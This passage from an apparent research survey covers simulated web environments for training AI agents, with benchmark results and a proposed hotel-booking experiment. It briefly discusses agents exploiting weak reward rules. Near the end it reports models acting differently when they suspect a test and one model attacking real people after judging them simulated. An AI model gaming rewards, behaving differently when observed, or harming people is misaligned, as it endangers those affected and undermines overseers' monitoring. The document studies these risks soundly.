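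Xiao and colleagues used WebWorld, their simulator of web pages, to generate recordings for training agents. A language model takes a specific task, such as booking a flight to London on March 15th, and removes the details, so the task becomes booking a flight somewhere at some time. The agent works through this vague task in the simulator. The language model then turns what happened into a new specific task, the agent attempts it, and the system keeps the recording if the agent succeeds. Presumably this helps because nobody can predict which flights a simulator will invent.

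After imitating 8,000 of these recordings, Qwen3-14B completed 24.3% of tasks on WebArena, a set of websites that researchers host themselves, up from 15.1%. Qwen3-8B improved from 9.8% to 20.7%. Neither model learned by reinforcement learning. The result shows that the simulator is useful, but Xiao and colleagues didn't train other agents on the same number of recordings from real sites or code environments, so it doesn't show that the simulator is better than those alternatives.

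WebWorld tends to be too optimistic, so the system may have kept some failed attempts as examples of success. The agents still improved, so these false successes were either rare or did less harm than the rest of the practice did good.

The simulator helped agents less when they used it to look ahead before acting. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, it raised the success rate from 64.3% to at most 67.5%. Xiao and colleagues concluded that such simulators are more useful as a source of training data.

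In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained a simulator on more than 10 million recordings from seven kinds of real environments, including search engines, command-line terminals and Android phones. They then used the simulator to train agents by reinforcement learning. In one experiment, it simulated 4,000 environments for OpenClaw, a platform for personal agents that handle email, scheduling and files. After training in them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, it reached only 66.7 and 47.8, so the simulator's specialized training mattered.

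For tasks with software tools, the simulator needed instructions for each task in addition to that training. The instructions specified which errors to produce, what information to withhold and what final state counted as success.

| How the 35-billion-parameter agent trained | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated practice | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulator without these instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
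| Simulator with these instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

The Qwen Team's explanation is that a simulator without enough information about the environment gives replies too unreliable for the agent to learn from.

### When simulated practice beat a live search engine

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that practice in a simulator can improve an agent more than practice with a live search engine. On WideSearch, a test in which an agent fills in a table of facts from the web, the agent started with an F1 score of 34.0 for individual table cells. Practice with a live search engine raised the score to 45.6, while practice with the simulator instead raised it to 50.3.

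The simulator presented fictional worlds rather than imitating the real web. The Qwen Team built 1,000 of them, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows. One contained a ranking of smartphones in 2029, with real brands and invented models. A program queried each database to get the correct answers, and the simulator wrote search results and web pages to fit the facts. The agent couldn't answer from memory, because the facts existed nowhere else. It also couldn't learn falsehoods about the real world, as it might from a simulator that invents plausible news.

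The simulator had instructions to make search results "tease information without fully answering", so the agent had to open pages to get the facts. By the end of the comparison, it was opening about 4.0 pages per task, up from 2.5. The agent that used the live search engine often found enough in the short summaries, and the number of pages it opened fell to 1.5 per task. WideSearch rewards complete answers, so the habit of opening pages probably helped.

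This makes it hard to say how much of the advantage came from simulation, and harder practice may explain the result just as well. A developer could also shorten the summaries from a real search engine, but the Qwen Team doesn't report trying that. The two agents must also have practised on different questions, since a live search engine can't find sales figures for an imaginary phone. The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps and one size of agent.

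Search is also easy to simulate in one respect, because looking something up doesn't change any facts. A simulated airline, by contrast, would have to keep track of which seats the agent had already booked. Language models make most of their mistakes in tracking an environment when an action changes several facts at once.

Another experiment suggests that some of the benefit doesn't require practice. The Qwen Team trained a similar agent only to predict how environments respond, without letting it act in them, and its WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2. The agent seems to have learned to anticipate the result of an action, and the accuracy of its predictions during terminal tasks rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

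### Practising on an invented person's computer

The first author of the Agent World Model paper also led a larger project, WildAWM. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) describes worlds that each contain an invented person's computer, with websites, software services and files that build up over several days. Every task requires the agent to click on the screen, call tools and type commands.

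In one WildAWM task, a technician needs a surge protector for a sports bar's display wall. The agent has to find the client's approval in a chat, compare an inventory with a specification sheet, and put the right product in a shopping cart. Two surge protectors have identical specifications, so the agent has to look at the product photos to find the white one with a digital display. It then writes a note and messages a colleague. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, completes only about 60% of WildAWM's tasks.

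Much of the work went into checking the tasks. Six agents attempt each task, three of them with hints. At least one agent must succeed, but the task counts as too easy if all three agents without hints succeed. The program that checks for success must report failure before any agent has acted. Its verdict on each attempt must also match the verdicts of two language-model judges, one of which inspects the computer. The system then tells that judge its verdict was wrong and asks it to look again, and the task fails if the judge changes its verdict.

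In an experiment with a small agent, Qwen3.5-4B, training helped much less when either of two checks on the tasks was removed. The agent averaged 22.3% on four tests before training and 31.9% after imitating recordings from fully checked tasks. When the researchers generated the tasks without requiring the judges to agree, the average after training was only 22.6%. Without the check that a task starts out unfinished, it was 24.1%.

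The main agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, first imitated 100 recordings of another model, GLM-5.2, and then practised on 208 tasks with reinforcement learning. Its average score on eight outside tests rose from 42.8 to 53.4. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 48.1, about half of that gain. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, the full training raised the agent's success rate from 69.6% to 80.8%. This is the best evidence from the six projects that practice in a synthetic world can improve an agent's performance on the real web.

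### What a Web World Model would need

A Web World Model already has some of what training requires. Its code holds the state, so a program can reset the environment by restoring the starting values and test for success by checking a stored balance or booking. The test should never rely on the language model's descriptions, because an agent could then earn a reward for a purchase that was described but never recorded in the state.

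Most of the seven demonstrations still need tasks. In the galaxy demonstration, for example, an agent might have to deliver medicine to three planets on limited fuel, using named actions that the developer provides.

When Wang and colleagues trained a small agent in only 10 environments, its performance got much worse, probably because it learned habits that worked only there. Training in 100 environments improved its performance, and training in 526 improved it further. The galaxy has an endless supply of planets, but they all follow the same rules, so for training, a million of them are arguably closer to one environment than to a million. A Web World Model for training would need many sets of rules, which means writing and checking more code.

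Training would also expose weak rules faster than human visitors do. In AI Spire, a player who wishes for a card with 999 burn may spoil one game. An agent rewarded for winning would make such wishes more and more often, until it did little else. Any field that lets the language model's output change the state without a proper limit is a possible shortcut to the reward.

Generating the language model's text could also take a lot of compute. With 1,024 copies and up to 20 actions in each, one training step could require 20,480 descriptions, and the 96 steps used for Agent World Model could require nearly two million. Saving and reusing the text would avoid most of these requests. It would also make comparisons between attempts fairer, since one attempt might otherwise succeed only because it got a clearer description.

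A world used to test agents rather than train them also has to be realistic, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found signs of such suspicion in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, but said little about how the model's behaviour changed. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which a model attacked real people after reasoning that they were simulated. It warns that the invalid justifications models give for such actions could make monitoring harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible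 are already weakening.

### A small experiment

A useful first experiment could test whether the design has any advantage for training by comparing three versions of one small world, and would not need 1,000 environments. The agent would have to read the language model's text to do well.

Suppose a booking site has 500 invented hotels. For each one, the developer records the price, the number of free rooms and ten other facts, such as whether it has a lift or accepts dogs. The agent can search a town, open a hotel's page, book a room or cancel a booking. One task might be to book two nights in a certain town, on a budget of 200 credits, at the cheapest hotel that has a lift and accepts dogs.

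| Version | Rooms and money | Hotel pages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code environment | Code | A template, such as "Dogs: yes" |
| Web World Model | Code | Prose that a language model writes from the stored facts |
| Pure simulator | A language model | Prose from the same language model |

The simulator would get the facts about the town's hotels at the start, so that all three versions describe the same places. It would then have to track rooms and money itself.

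All three versions would use the same 200 training tasks, the same small open-weight agent and the same number of attempts. In the first two, code would decide whether a booking meets the request. In the third, a language model would judge from the transcript, because a pure simulator has no code to check the booking. The researchers could still replay the agent's actions in the code afterwards to count how often the simulator rewarded a booking that should have failed.

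The final test should favour none of the three. It could use 300 new tasks on a site with a different layout, where people wrote the hotel pages and code tracks the bookings. An untrained copy of the agent would take the same test. An established test such as WebArena could then show whether any improvement extends beyond hotels.

With 300 tasks and success rates around 50%, the margin of error for the difference between two agents is roughly:

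1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 300) ≈ 0.08

A difference of less than about eight percentage points could therefore be due to chance. Giving every agent the same tasks should narrow this margin somewhat. Training the same version twice can also give different results, so the researchers should train each version at least three times.

The experiment would take fairly little compute. With 40 training steps per run, 8 tasks per step and 8 attempts at each task, the agent makes 2,560 attempts per run. At ten actions per attempt, the simulator has to write 25,600 replies, or 76,800 for three runs. The Web World Model needs 500 hotel pages, which the language model can write once and the program can reuse.

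If the agent trained in the Web World Model did clearly better than the one trained in the fixed environment, practice with varied prose would be worth paying for. If they did equally well, a developer might as well use templates. If it did worse, the cause could be errors in the hotel pages, such as a mention of a lift that doesn't exist. The researchers could test this by correcting the pages and training the agent again.

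This setup barely tests the simulator's main strength, because the agent has only four possible actions. A second round could let the agent message hotels, for example to ask whether a guest can arrive at three in the morning. The simulator could agree immediately and treat the arrangement as settled. In the Web World Model, a language model could also write a reply agreeing to the late arrival, but it would take effect only if a programmer had included a field for it.
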